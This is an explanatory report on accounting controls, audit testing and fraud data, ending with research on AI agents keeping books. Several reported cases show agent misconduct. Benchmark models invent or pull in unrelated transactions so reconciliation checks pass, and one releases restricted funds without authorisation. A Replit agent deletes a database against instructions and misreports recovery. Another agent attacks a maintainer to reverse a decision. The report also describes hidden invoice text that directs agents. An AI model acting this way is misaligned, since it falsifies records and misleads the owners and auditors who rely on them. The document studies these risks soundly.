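Citigroup described the mistake as one between two of its own ledger accounts, so the debits and credits presumably balanced. The two people who missed it were both dealing with the transaction itself, while the third person caught it by looking at its effect on the balances. People who look at the same thing can easily make the same mistake, and AI checkers may too.

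This is weaker evidence for balance checks than it may seem, because $81 trillion is far more than the total assets of any bank. An extra $81,000 might not have stood out. Citigroup also had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year, in which it processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. There were 13 the year before, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin saw.

### Synapse and other people's money

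Reconciliation matters more when the money belongs to customers. Synapse, an American company, connected financial apps to banks. The banks held the customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept records of how much belonged to each person. When Synapse went bankrupt in 2024, many customers could not access their money for months. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, received more than a thousand inquiries and complaints, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC Issues Proposal to Improve Bank Recordkeeping of Fintech Custodial Accounts*.

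Synapse's records were hard to reconcile and their accuracy was in doubt, according to Reg Report's *Proposal would require better recordkeeping on certain fintech deposits in insured banks* (2024). Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, told American Banker that the banks could have spotted the problems much sooner if they had kept better records and reconciled them often.

A pooled bank account needs two kinds of check. The first compares the bank balance with the total of the customers' recorded balances. If the account holds $1,000,000 and the recorded balances add up to $1,050,000, this check shows that $50,000 is missing, but not whose it is. It also can't detect that $500 of Ann's money has been credited to Bob, because the total stays the same. For the second check, somebody independent of the record-keeper sends customers their statements, so that Ann might notice the error.

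### What US and UK regulators require

In September 2024, the FDIC proposed a rule to make banks keep better records of who owns the money in pooled accounts that customers can use for payments. A bank could still have another company keep the records, but it would need to have continuous access to them, reconcile them daily, and get an independent check every year, according to Fenwick's *FDIC Proposes More Oversight on Custodial Deposit Accounts*. An executive would also have to certify each year that the bank had implemented and tested its record-keeping, the ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported.

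These requirements meet much of the independence test. A company like Synapse could still create the list of balances, but it could not withhold the list from the bank, and an outsider would check it. Daily reconciliation would also leave less time for an error to grow.

There is no sign that the proposal had become a final rule by October 2026. Hill, who has since become the FDIC's chairman, voted to publish it but doubted whether the agency had the legal power to impose all of it, and he wanted to exempt arrangements below a certain size. The FDIC withdrew proposals on brokered deposits, the governance of large banks and changes in bank control in March 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *FDIC shelves brokered deposit and big bank rules* (2025), but that summary does not mention this one. For now, US banks should treat daily reconciliation of these records as a proposal rather than a requirement.

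In Britain, new rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), set out in *PS25/12*, took effect on 7 May 2026. They apply to payment firms and electronic money issuers, which must "safeguard" customers' funds so that the money is available if the firm fails. In recent high-profile failures, the shortfall averaged 65% of customers' funds, according to FF News' *FCA Safeguarding Reforms Will Strengthen Consumer Trust in Payments Sector* (2026).

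According to The Payments Association's *Navigating the FCA’s new safeguarding rules for payments firms*, each firm must now do an internal and an external reconciliation at least once every "reconciliation day", which excludes weekends, bank holidays and days when relevant foreign markets are closed. The internal reconciliation checks whether the firm has set aside the amount it should have for customers. If a firm owes customers £4.2 million and has set aside £4.1 million, it is £100,000 short.

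But a firm could pass that test with two false figures of its own. The external reconciliation is harder to fake because it uses outside records, such as those of the bank holding the money. It still cannot show that the firm has listed every customer. A firm that left £300,000 of customers' balances off its list would set aside too little, and its bank's records would match the lower figure.

The FCA seems aware that reconciliation can become a formality. It reminded firms that reconciliation is meant to check accuracy, not simply to keep records, according to CMS's *FCA strengthens safeguarding regime for payments and e-money firms*. Firms must also send the FCA monthly safeguarding reports and keep a "resolution pack" of records for use if they fail.

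The rules do not cover every payment firm, because small payment institutions can choose whether to opt in (Saffery, *UK FCA safeguarding changes*). The FCA had planned a stricter regime that would place customers' money in a statutory trust, but it will consult again first and has given no date.

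## Testing whether the controls work

Any control can become a formality. The furniture importer's owner may have divided the permissions, restricted her administrator and arranged to get statements straight from the bank, but she still doesn't know whether anyone follows the rules in a busy week. To find out, she needs someone who has no part in the work to test the controls.

### Design and operation

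Suppose the importer has a rule that the warehouse manager must find the delivery in his log and initial the haulier's invoice before releasing the payment. An auditor tests the rule's design by assuming that the manager follows it perfectly and looking for a way to make a false payment anyway. If the rule covers invoices but not deposits, the bookkeeper can ask him to send £18,400 to the invented haulier as a deposit for next month's work. The auditor tests the rule's operation by checking whether the manager looks at the log.

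The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of American listed companies, makes the same distinction. Its *AS 2201* adds that whoever performs a control must have the authority and competence to do it properly. For example, a trainee who initials invoices but would not dare refuse one does not meet this requirement.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. Koss's rule about approving large invoices had a design fault, because it did not cover cashier's cheques, so Koss needed a different rule. Allfirst's policy of confirming every trade was sound, but staff stopped applying it to Rusnak's options, and Allfirst needed someone to notice that they had.

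### Stronger and weaker tests

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually provide. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, as applied to the warehouse manager's rule.

| Test | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the manager how he checks invoices | He describes the rule instead of what he does |
| Observation | Watches him check this morning's invoices | He takes more care when someone is watching |
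| Inspection | Looks for his initials on old invoices | He initialled the whole pile without opening the log |
| Re-performance | Looks up each delivery in the log himself | The log is false |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Inspection has limits too, as the signed front sheets in the Post Office's payroll department showed.

Auditors often judge the design of controls by doing a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its start to its entry in the books, using the same documents and software as the staff. For example, an auditor might start with the order for a lorry and ask at each step what would happen if a document were missing.

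Controls built into software need fewer repeated tests. If the accounting package blocks a user account from paying an invoice that it entered, the auditor may learn as much from one attempt as from 50, because the program does the same thing every time until somebody changes it. The auditor also has to find out who could change the setting and whether anyone did so during the year. The best user account to test is the one that worries the auditor most, in case an administrator has exempted it.

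The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them. For example, a bookkeeper who knows the auditor always checks entries from March can post false ones in June.

### What US law requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404(b) requires companies to have outside auditors assess their controls over financial reporting, according to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides* (2017). Managers also make their own assessment. The requirement took effect in November 2004 for companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares, so a firm like the importer would have been far too small to be covered.

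The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are faults in the controls that leave a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. A single material weakness is enough for the auditor to call the controls ineffective, even if the accounts are correct, because the test is what could go wrong. Giving one bookkeeper all five permissions is therefore a weakness even if the bookkeeper is honest.

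A compensating control can make up for such a fault if it is precise enough. The importer's owner might glance at total freight costs every month. She would probably notice a rise from £60,000 to £78,400, but not one from £60,000 to £61,840.

These audits are not designed to catch every theft. Auditors only have to test controls whose failure could lead to a material misstatement, and £18,400 is immaterial to a large retailer. Its auditor could correctly report that the controls were effective while a clerk was stealing that much every year.

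### Fifty-nine entries

Checking every document by hand takes too long, so auditors usually test a sample. Suppose the importer posted 10,000 journal entries last year, and each should have a supporting document. The auditor picks 59 entries at random and finds a document for each one.

If 5% of the entries had no document, each pick would have a 95% chance of being fine. The chance of 59 good picks in a row would be

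0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048,

or just under 5%. If more than 5% had no document, a clean sample would be even less likely. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the entries lack a document. With 58 picks, the chance would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high.

"95% confidence" means that if exactly 5% of the entries were faulty, an auditor who used this method repeatedly would wrongly pass them about one time in 20.

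The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because a failure rate just under 5% would mean almost 500 failures in 10,000 entries. To bring the limit down to 1%, the auditor would need a sample of 299 with no failures. If he finds one failure among the 59, he can say only that the failure rate is below about 8%. To allow for one failure and still claim a rate below 5%, he would have had to plan a sample of 93.

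A clean sample is poor evidence that no single entry is false.

| False entries among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 59 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59% |
| 10 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 500 | 95% |

An auditor would have to check a random sample of 9,500 out of 10,000 entries to have a 95% chance of picking one particular entry. Random samples can show whether staff usually follow a rule, but they can miss a single payment like the one used to steal £18,400.

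He can improve his chances by looking where false entries are most likely. If only 40 of the year's payments went to new suppliers, he can check all 40. At Allfirst, where about half of the currency options were false, a random sample of five would have had a 97% chance of including a false one.

### Entries missing from the list

A sample can include only what is on the list it is drawn from. If the bookkeeper left a payment out of the books, all 59 sampled entries could have perfect documents and the test would still miss that payment.

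The auditor can at least check that he has the whole ledger by adding the entries on his list to each account's opening balance and comparing the result with the closing balance. If cash began the month at £70,000 and the listed entries reduce it by £25,000, it should end at £45,000. If the ledger shows £42,900, his list is missing entries worth £2,100. Gaps in the entry numbers are another warning that entries are missing.

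This reveals an entry that somebody removed from the list before handing it over, but not a payment or sale that nobody recorded. To find one of those, the auditor has to sample an outside record, for example by picking 59 lines from the bank statement and looking for each one in the ledger.

### Testing every entry

A computer can check all 10,000 entries in seconds, which removes the luck of the draw. This works well when a failure leaves a trace in the data. For example, the auditor can search for:

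- payments released by the user account that created the supplier;
- two payments of the same amount to suppliers with similar names;
- entries posted to a month after it closed;
- approval limits that somebody raised and then lowered on the same day.

The second search would have found the duplicate payment to Marsh Haulage, which a sample would almost certainly have missed.

But no search of the ledger alone can expose the invented haulier, although one that compares every freight bill with the warehouse's log could.

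False alarms also take time. Suppose one entry in 10,000 is false, and a search flags it along with 2% of the genuine ones. Investigating all 201 flagged entries at ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours to find one theft, and a tired reviewer may dismiss the false entry. A search that flags only 0.2% of genuine entries would leave 21 to investigate, which would take three and a half hours.

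### Management override

Some false entries pass every test of the ordinary controls because the person in charge ordered them. Suppose the importer wants a bank loan, and the owner tells the bookkeeper to record £50,000 of January's sales in December. The bookkeeper is allowed to post the entry, and the owner to approve it. Auditors call it management override when someone in authority sets aside controls that bind everyone else.

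The PCAOB requires auditors to consider whether a company's controls address this risk. It points them to late or unusual journal entries, adjustments made while closing the books, transactions with related parties, managers' estimates, and pressures that might tempt managers to falsify results. The risk may be greater at smaller companies, where senior managers do more of the accounting themselves.

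An auditor could look for override in the importer's books by taking a full list of manual journal entries straight from the system. He would pick out entries posted in the last days of the year or just after it, entries that increase profit, and entries by people who rarely post them. He would then trace each one to a document from outside the accounting department. A dispatch note dated 9 January would expose the £50,000 entry. He could also ask the bookkeeper privately whether anyone had told her to post something she thought was wrong.

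It is harder to check the person in charge. The PCAOB suggests that a smaller listed company might rely on closer supervision by its audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts. The importer has no such committee, so its bank would have to rely on an outside accountant whom the owner pays.

For its 2026 report, ACFE asked fraud examiners for the main weakness behind each case. They named a lack of controls in 33% of cases, override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. The examiners may have used "override" more broadly than auditors do. They named it about as often for ordinary employees as for managers and executives, although employees have little authority to abuse, so they probably also counted employees who found a way round a control.

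Authority seems to make fraud more expensive. Owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds, with a median loss of $475,000 and a median duration of 23 months. For ordinary employees, the medians were $50,000 and eight months.

### Collusion

Dividing duties works only if people don't conspire. If the importer's bookkeeper and warehouse manager agree to share the money, she can enter a false invoice, and he can log a false delivery and release the payment. An auditor who re-performs the check will find that the invoice matches the log. To uncover the fraud, the auditor would have to ask someone outside the plot, such as a forklift driver, whether the goods arrived.

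In the ACFE survey, 49% of frauds involved more than one person.

| Number of people | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

The larger groups did not last longer than lone thieves, but they took money about six times as fast.

ACFE's survey does not show that conspirators defeat separation of duties half the time. It includes bribery, which always needs two people, and the accomplice was often a supplier or customer instead of a colleague. It also leaves out dishonest employees who gave up because they could not find an accomplice. The size of the losses may also reflect opportunity, since three people who can get round the controls on a large contract can steal more than one person with a petty cash box.

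### How frauds come to light

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in the survey, far more than internal audit (15%) or management review (13%). Account reconciliation uncovered 5%, automated transaction monitoring 3% and external audit 2%. More than four-fifths of the victims had external audits, so 2% is low even for an audit that looks only for large errors.

These shares do not rank the methods by quality, because a reconciliation that deters a thief never appears in the figures and many victims had no automated monitoring. But the shares suggest that a firm should make it easy to report a suspicion. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. The importer could give its hauliers an email address that goes to the owner, not the bookkeeper.

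ACFE's evidence on training people to recognise fraud is less convincing. ACFE says trained employees were more than twice as likely to provide a useful tip, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received the training. But 67% of the victim organisations offered it, so most whistleblowers would have been trained even if training made no difference. Adjusting for that reduces the figure to roughly 1.2 times.

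### Do firms with controls lose less?

For each of 18 controls, ACFE compared victims that had the control with victims that did not. Every control was associated with a lower median loss. The table shows five of them.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
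| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |

A code of conduct that tells employees not to steal is unlikely to halve losses by itself. Firms that have one probably differ in other ways, such as having better accountants or several of the other 17 controls, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of one control from the rest. Differences in size are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because median losses were similar at the smallest and largest organisations.

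The choice of cases may also distort the results. ACFE asked each examiner about the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, with a known culprit, and only 2,402 of 10,276 responses were usable. If firms with weak controls never discover their smaller frauds, their median loss will look higher than it is. On the other hand, the results don't include the losses a control avoids by preventing a fraud altogether.

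The results for surprise audits and management review are still plausible, because both give someone a chance to find a fraud sooner, and frauds were shorter where these controls were in place. ACFE's figures are reasonable grounds for trying them, but a firm that introduces surprise audits should not expect its losses to fall by half.

### Weak controls and later fraud

Many accountants doubt that controls can stop fraud by top executives. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants warned in 2005 that even effective controls could not be relied on to do this, because senior managers can override them. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) tested the idea in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, using auditors' opinions under section 404(b).

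In a 2015 version of the paper, Donelson and colleagues collected 14,093 of these opinions for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. Auditors had reported at least one material weakness in 1,488 of them. The researchers used settled shareholder lawsuits and government enforcement actions to look for accounting frauds that came to light in the three years after each opinion. They found 127 frauds, and more than 90% of the cases named the chief executive or the finance chief.

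To make the comparison fairer, the researchers paired 1,406 opinions that reported a weakness with 1,406 that reported none, matching the companies on size, losses, mergers and other features. Fraud came to light after 35 of the opinions that reported a weakness (2.49%) and 13 of the others (0.92%).

Company-wide weaknesses, such as poorly trained accounting staff, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to one process did not. In 27 cases, the fraud was already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, but the weakness was in the same area as the fraud in only five of them. Repairing only the process that an auditor criticises may therefore do little about fraud if supervision is poor throughout the company.

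The link between reported weaknesses and fraud has other possible explanations. A reported weakness might prompt lawyers and regulators to investigate, which would expose more frauds even if no more took place. But the result held when the researchers removed cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the weakness. Another possibility is that careless managers tolerate both weak controls and fraud, without one leading to the other. In that case, weaknesses should also have predicted frauds that began later, but they did not.

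These checks make it more likely that weak controls gave executives an opportunity. They cannot rule out unmeasured differences between the companies, and 35 and 13 are small numbers.

The opinions also give investors only limited warning of fraud. According to the American Accounting Association, only 36 of the 127 frauds followed a reported weakness. In the matched sample, fraud came to light after fewer than 3% of the opinions that reported a weakness.

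### The cost of controls

In July 2017, the president of the New York Stock Exchange told Congress that section 404(b) had imposed "significant cost" without clear evidence that it reduced fraud. He blamed it for much of the fall in the number of listed companies. Compliance Week reported that the number had roughly halved in two decades and that a House subcommittee was looking into whether the rule was one of the causes. Ege replied that his study did not address cost but should make lawmakers think hard before repealing or weakening the rule. A higher rate of fraud at companies with weak controls does not show that the audits are worth what they cost.

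Cost is a stronger objection for small firms, which have fewer people to share the work. In the ACFE survey, 16% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had surprise audits, compared with 52% of larger ones. For fraud hotlines, the figures were 24% and 85%. Yet the small organisations' median loss was $126,000, which would hurt them far more than it would a multinational.

The PCAOB accepts that a small company with few accounting staff may be unable to divide duties fully, and tells the auditor to judge whether the company's alternative controls work. It also accepts less formal paperwork, as long as the auditor does more than ask questions.

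The choice of control matters because some controls cost more than the fraud they prevent. Suppose the importer would otherwise lose £90,000 to fraud once every 20 years, or £4,500 a year on average. An extra clerk at £30,000 a year would cost far more than that, even if he prevented every theft. If the owner spends two hours a month on checks and values her time at £50 an hour, the checks cost £1,200 a year and would pay for themselves by preventing 27% of the expected loss. They might also catch honest mistakes, and recovering one duplicate payment of £18,400 would cover 15 years of her time.

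The frequency of theft used here is a guess, and so is any figure the owner might use for her own firm. An average can also make the risk look smaller than it is. If the importer has only £80,000 in the bank, it may not survive a £90,000 loss in a single year.

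## How AI agents behave when they keep financial records

Auditors have a fair idea of the mistakes human bookkeepers make, and can ask them why they posted an entry. AI agents have kept books for a much shorter time, so their mistakes are less familiar. Since 2025, researchers and software companies have tested how accurately language models keep books, but they have paid less attention to what an agent does when two figures that should agree don't. This behavior matters most when the agent can change its own records.

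### Drafting an entry and posting it

An agent drafts a journal entry when it proposes the ledger accounts and amounts for somebody else to accept. It posts the entry when it writes it into the ledger, which changes the balances. At the furniture importer, an agent might repeat the bookkeeper's mistake of putting a haulier's invoice under warehouse repairs. She can fix a draft before it affects the balances, but once the agent has posted the entry, correcting it takes a reversing entry.

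The German software company SAP sells an agent that drafts accrual entries. According to SAP's *Accounting Accruals Agent*, it calculates accruals from past data and the firm's accounting policies, then lists entries for accountants to review and confirm. In April, the accounting software company Puzzle (2026) released AI Close to all the accounting firms that use its system. The product's agents draft journal entries, prepare reconciliations and carry out other month-end tasks inside the ledger, so nobody has to copy their work into it. In a separate guide to month-end agents, Puzzle recommends that a person approve journal entries, accruals and anything unusual before they reach the books.

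Some designs leave people out of the process. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes a catalogue of agents for large companies. One prepares journal entries from outside data, with the promised benefit of faster "zero-touch" processing. Another uses matching rules to clear open items, such as invoices that have no matching payment yet. Cleared items no longer appear on the list of differences that a reviewer would look at.

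Most of these descriptions come from people who build or sell the agents. They show what a finance team can buy, but not how many teams let an agent post entries without supervision.

Some evidence suggests that agents and similar tools help accountants who stay in charge. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) summarises a study by Stanford and MIT of firms that used AI bookkeeping tools. Accountants with the tools closed the month 7.5 days sooner on average and moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to other work, such as talking to clients. Their ledgers were more detailed and no less accurate. But the accountants were still doing the accounting, so the study cannot show how an agent would perform alone.

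### One company's books for a year

In July 2025, the New York firm Penrose published AccountingBench. Penrose took a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, had language models close the books month by month, and compared the models' balances with those of a certified accountant.

After one month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later in the year, the gap passed 15%, or about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant.

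Some of this growth occurs because each month opens with the previous month's closing cash balance, so an uncorrected error remains in every later month. But an extra error of 1% each month, always in the same direction, would add up to only about 12% over a year. The models probably did worse in later months than in the first. They sometimes recorded transactions before working out what the source data meant, then struggled to undo the mistakes, and eventually stopped trying.

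The models also had to pass reconciliation checks, and they kept passing them while the books got worse. In a passage that readers quoted on the technology forum Hacker News (in a discussion copied on frontpage), Penrose explained that a model could pass a check by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up". Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this.

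AccountingBench covered only one company, the models are now more than a year old, and the passage does not give the number of false transactions. The benchmark is still the most direct evidence that a language model with control of a ledger may falsify it to pass a check.

### Why the check cannot tell

In accounting, a plug is an entry that exists only to make two figures agree, and a check can miss one. Suppose the importer's cash ledger account shows £44,740 and the bank statement shows £42,900, because the bank has paid an insurance premium of £1,840 by direct debit and nobody has recorded it. The owner tells an agent to close the month once the difference is zero. The agent can bring the difference to zero in at least four ways.

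| What the agent does | Journal entry | Difference | What the books then show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the insurer's notice and records the premium | Debit insurance £1,840; credit cash £1,840 | £0 | The truth |
| Writes off the difference | Debit sundry costs £1,840; credit cash £1,840 | £0 | A cost that nobody can explain |
| Picks an unpaid bill for the same amount | Debit trade payables £1,840; credit cash £1,840 | £0 | A haulier paid who is still waiting for his money |
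| Invents a delivery | Debit freight costs £1,840; credit cash £1,840 | £0 | A lorry that never came |

All four entries credit cash with £1,840, and the check covers only cash, so it doesn't constrain the debit, which records what the money was for. The bank statement is independent evidence of how much money left the account, but it can't verify the agent's explanation.

The owner could catch the last three entries by asking for the document supporting each one. Comparing the payee on the statement with the payee in the books would also expose the third and fourth. Both checks take longer than a subtraction, so a firm that buys an agent to save time may be tempted to skip them.

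One commenter in the Hacker News discussion suggested letting a model retry until its work passes automatic tests. That can work well in programming if the tests are thorough, but with a weak test such as this one, each attempt gives the agent another chance to pass for the wrong reason. The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop with the £1,840 unexplained, because if its instructions treat an open difference as a failure, a plug is the easiest way to succeed.

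### APEX-Accounting

Models have improved a great deal since AccountingBench, but they are still unreliable at keeping financial records. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in July 2026. Mercor, which tests AI models, built the benchmark with Ramp, which sells finance software, so both have a commercial interest in the subject.

Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years in the profession, helped create ten fictional companies and 160 tasks. The tasks include reconciling ledger accounts, entering transactions, calculating accruals and explaining why costs differ from the budget. For each task, an AI model had to find about seven or eight relevant files among company records that include deliberate contradictions. An expert wrote a reference answer and a list of points to check, averaging nearly 14 per task.

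Each model tried every task eight times. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score, with 56.4% of the points, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5%. The lowest score was 24.4%.

These averages give credit for partly correct work, so they are of limited use to a firm that needs correct books. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once in eight tries, more than any other model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of getting tasks completely right all eight times, at 2.6%, or about four tasks. For 93 of the 160 tasks, no model got everything right in any try. An agent that got a monthly close right nine times out of ten would have only a 28% chance of getting all twelve right in a year.

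How much a firm spends on each task can greatly affect how well an agent performs. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% with a limit of $1 per task and 55.2% with a limit of $50, when it used $32.36 on average. Muse Spark 1.1 scored within four points of Claude Fable 5 under the $50 limit but cost only $5.25 per task. A firm that tests an expensive model and then cuts its budget may therefore get much worse books than it did in the trial.

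Benchek and colleagues also examined 74 poor attempts by the three best models. Most failed because of faulty reasoning, and none because of trouble using the software. The models often found the right documents and calculated the right figures, then used the wrong source or left a correct result out of the final answer. In one case, an organisation held $15,000 that it could release only with the donor's written permission. Claude Fable 5 treated a report by the organisation's own program director as that permission and released the money. An employee who did this, even by honest mistake, would have bypassed the authorisation step.

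### A reconciliation of zero with zero

One of the published examples shows how a model can take two matching records as proof that both are right. A law firm had paid outside lawyers $23,500 for work on a client's case. Under its contract with the client, the firm expected to recover the money and should have recorded the sum as an asset, but its bookkeepers recorded it as an ordinary expense.

The task was to reconcile the firm's list of advances with the ledger and look for costs recorded in the wrong place. Both records showed a balance of zero. Muse Spark 1.1 reported that the records agreed, corrected some labels on $2,950 of other costs and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. It had found the lawyers' bills but had not opened the document that made them recoverable. It earned 11 of the 24 points.

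The two figures in this reconciliation matched from the start because the same $23,500 was missing from both, not because anyone had forced them to match. A model or person that stops checking when the difference is zero will miss this kind of error.

The scores probably understate what these models can do on typical work. Mercor chose tasks on which three slightly older models had done badly, and did not let the models being tested ask questions the way a junior accountant would. The experts' answers get full marks by definition, but an ordinary bookkeeper might well lose some marks.

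In other ways, the test is easier than a real job. The grader saw only the model's final message, so it mainly judged drafts. Each company's books also stop at a single month-end, so the results cannot show whether the 2026 models would let errors build up over a year, as the 2025 models did.

### Balance sheets that do not follow from their entries

A firm may also want to know whether an agent's summary matches the agent's own bookkeeping. In June 2026, *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues) tested this by giving six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from fictional businesses. Each model had to write the journal entries, cite a document for each entry and produce the final balance sheet.

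The researchers then fed the model's entries into a simple accounting program to calculate the balance sheet. They scored this balance sheet separately from the one the model stated. The two can differ; for example, a model might report current assets of $48,500 when its own entries add up to $51,300.

DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but the model stated the correct one in only 6.7%. Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points between these two rates. GPT-5 was more consistent. No model stated the correct balance sheet in more than 46% of cases.

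Accounting packages already do this addition, so a firm can avoid most of the problem by taking its balance sheet from the package. The risk remains in anything the agent writes in its own words. If it emails the owner that the firm has £48,500, she should check that figure against the ledger before spending the money.

Wrong citations were harder to fix. In a smaller set of cases, Tumpati and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries that had the right ledger accounts and amounts. Telling it more firmly to cite correctly lowered that figure by only 1.4 percentage points. An auditor who looked up one of these wrong citations would find a real invoice for something else.

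### What happened when the models saw the difference

The same researchers tried a remedy that resembles the importer's instruction to get the difference to zero. The program showed the model where and by how much its stated balance sheet differed from its entries, then let it revise its answer once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models they tested.

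Some of the document bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose total did not match its lines. The right response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. After the feedback, the rate at which the smaller models identified the contradiction fell by 13 to 52 percentage points. This part of the study included only 23 such bundles, so the falls amount to roughly 3 to 12 bundles.

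That is a small sample, and the models may not have invented anything. They may have focused on the difference they were shown and neglected the rest of the task. Either way, the owner could receive a tidy balance sheet when the models should have asked her a question.

### Models that find errors everywhere

Agents can also report errors that do not exist. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, took published accounts from 43 large American companies and made copies with one wrong figure each. The main comparison used the 43 originals and 62 altered copies. The models had a list of relationships to check, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity.

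Nine of the 14 complete runs wrongly reported an error in at least 41 of the 43 correct sets of accounts. A program that printed "error" every time would have caught all 62 altered sets and been right 59% of the time, so a high detection rate alone means very little.

One run caught every altered set and raised no false alarms. But companies usually round the figures in their accounts, and with realistic rounding the same model missed 13 of the 62. Panda attributes much of the variation to the instructions and the way the figures were presented, and does not treat the results as a ranking. With a different prompt, some models might have raised fewer false alarms.

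### Tests by companies that sell accounting software

Software vendors have also run tests, usually with higher scores. DualEntry, which sells an accounting system, gave 19 general-purpose models 101 tasks, including bank reconciliation and month-end close. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported a best score of 77.3%. In DualEntry's later *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, the leading model still missed about one task in six.

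Digits, another vendor, tested only one task, categorizing 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Its own product came first with 97.8% accuracy, 17 points ahead of the best general-purpose model. That is about 44 mistakes for the product and 380 for the general-purpose model. Five general-purpose models beat the outsourced human accountants, which none had done in Digits' earlier rounds of testing.

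Both companies profit if customers decide that a general chatbot is not good enough, and Digits designed the contest it won. The comparison with people is more interesting, because Digits had less to gain from it. Agents may already sort transactions better than some people do, but they are still poor at closing a month's books, so a firm could reasonably let an agent do only the sorting.

### Mistakes, planted instructions and false entries

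The accounting tests above measure mistakes. An agent can also post a false entry because it followed an instruction hidden in a document, or post one that its own notes show to be untrue. The ledger entry can look the same in all three cases.

The agent might have recorded the invented delivery for £1,840 because it misread a haulier's quotation as an invoice. The haulier might also have put a sentence in tiny white type at the foot of a PDF, telling any software that reads it to treat the bill as approved. A language model receives both the document and the instructions from the agent's owner as text, and may act on a command in the document. Another possibility is that the agent found no explanation for the £1,840 and made up a delivery so that it could finish.

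There is plenty of evidence that AI agents make mistakes when they keep financial records, but the evidence that they follow planted instructions comes from outside bookkeeping. Security researchers have repeatedly used hidden text to make AI assistants misuse email and web pages, and an agent that reads suppliers' invoices has a similar weakness. *APEX-Accounting* and *FinBalance* use conflicting facts as traps rather than planted commands, so their scores don't show how often an agent would obey instructions hidden in a fraudulent invoice.

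Knowingly false entries are the hardest to establish, because someone has to show that the agent knew the entry was wrong. The agent's working notes might provide that evidence, for example if they record that it found no delivery just before it posted one. Penrose's account comes closest to showing such knowledge, since the models broke an explicit instruction not to invent transactions, but it doesn't settle whether they lost track of the instruction or deliberately ignored it. The ledger is false either way, but the remedy may differ, because clearer instructions might help a model that loses track of them but would do little about one that deliberately ignores them.

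More general research suggests that she should not rule out the worse possibility. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations with models from six companies, including its own, and looked for agents that seriously acted against the interests of the people they worked for. The researchers found failures by searching for them under controlled conditions. This is a sensible way to discover what can go wrong, but it does not show how often such failures occur in ordinary office work.

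### Incidents outside accounting

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an application. This is the best-known case of an agent damaging business records, though it did not involve a ledger. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

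Lemkin also said that the agent had produced made-up data and misreported the results of tests. This is one customer's experience with one product, and programming gives an agent more freedom than most accounting packages do. The false statement about recovery still matters for bookkeeping, because someone who had relied on the agent's description of the damage would not have tried to recover the data.

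Anthropic also describes a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected a code change that an autonomous agent had proposed. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

Neither the incidents nor the simulations measure how often agents falsify ledgers, and there seems to be no published figure. A researcher could get one by giving agents a set of books with a difference that no document explains, telling them to close the month, and counting how many leave the difference open. *Anchor* (2026) describes ERP-Bench, which already uses part of this method. It has agents work in Odoo, a business software package, then inspects the records to check whether they completed the task and whether they left unrelated records alone.

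## Limiting what an AI agent can post, reverse or approve

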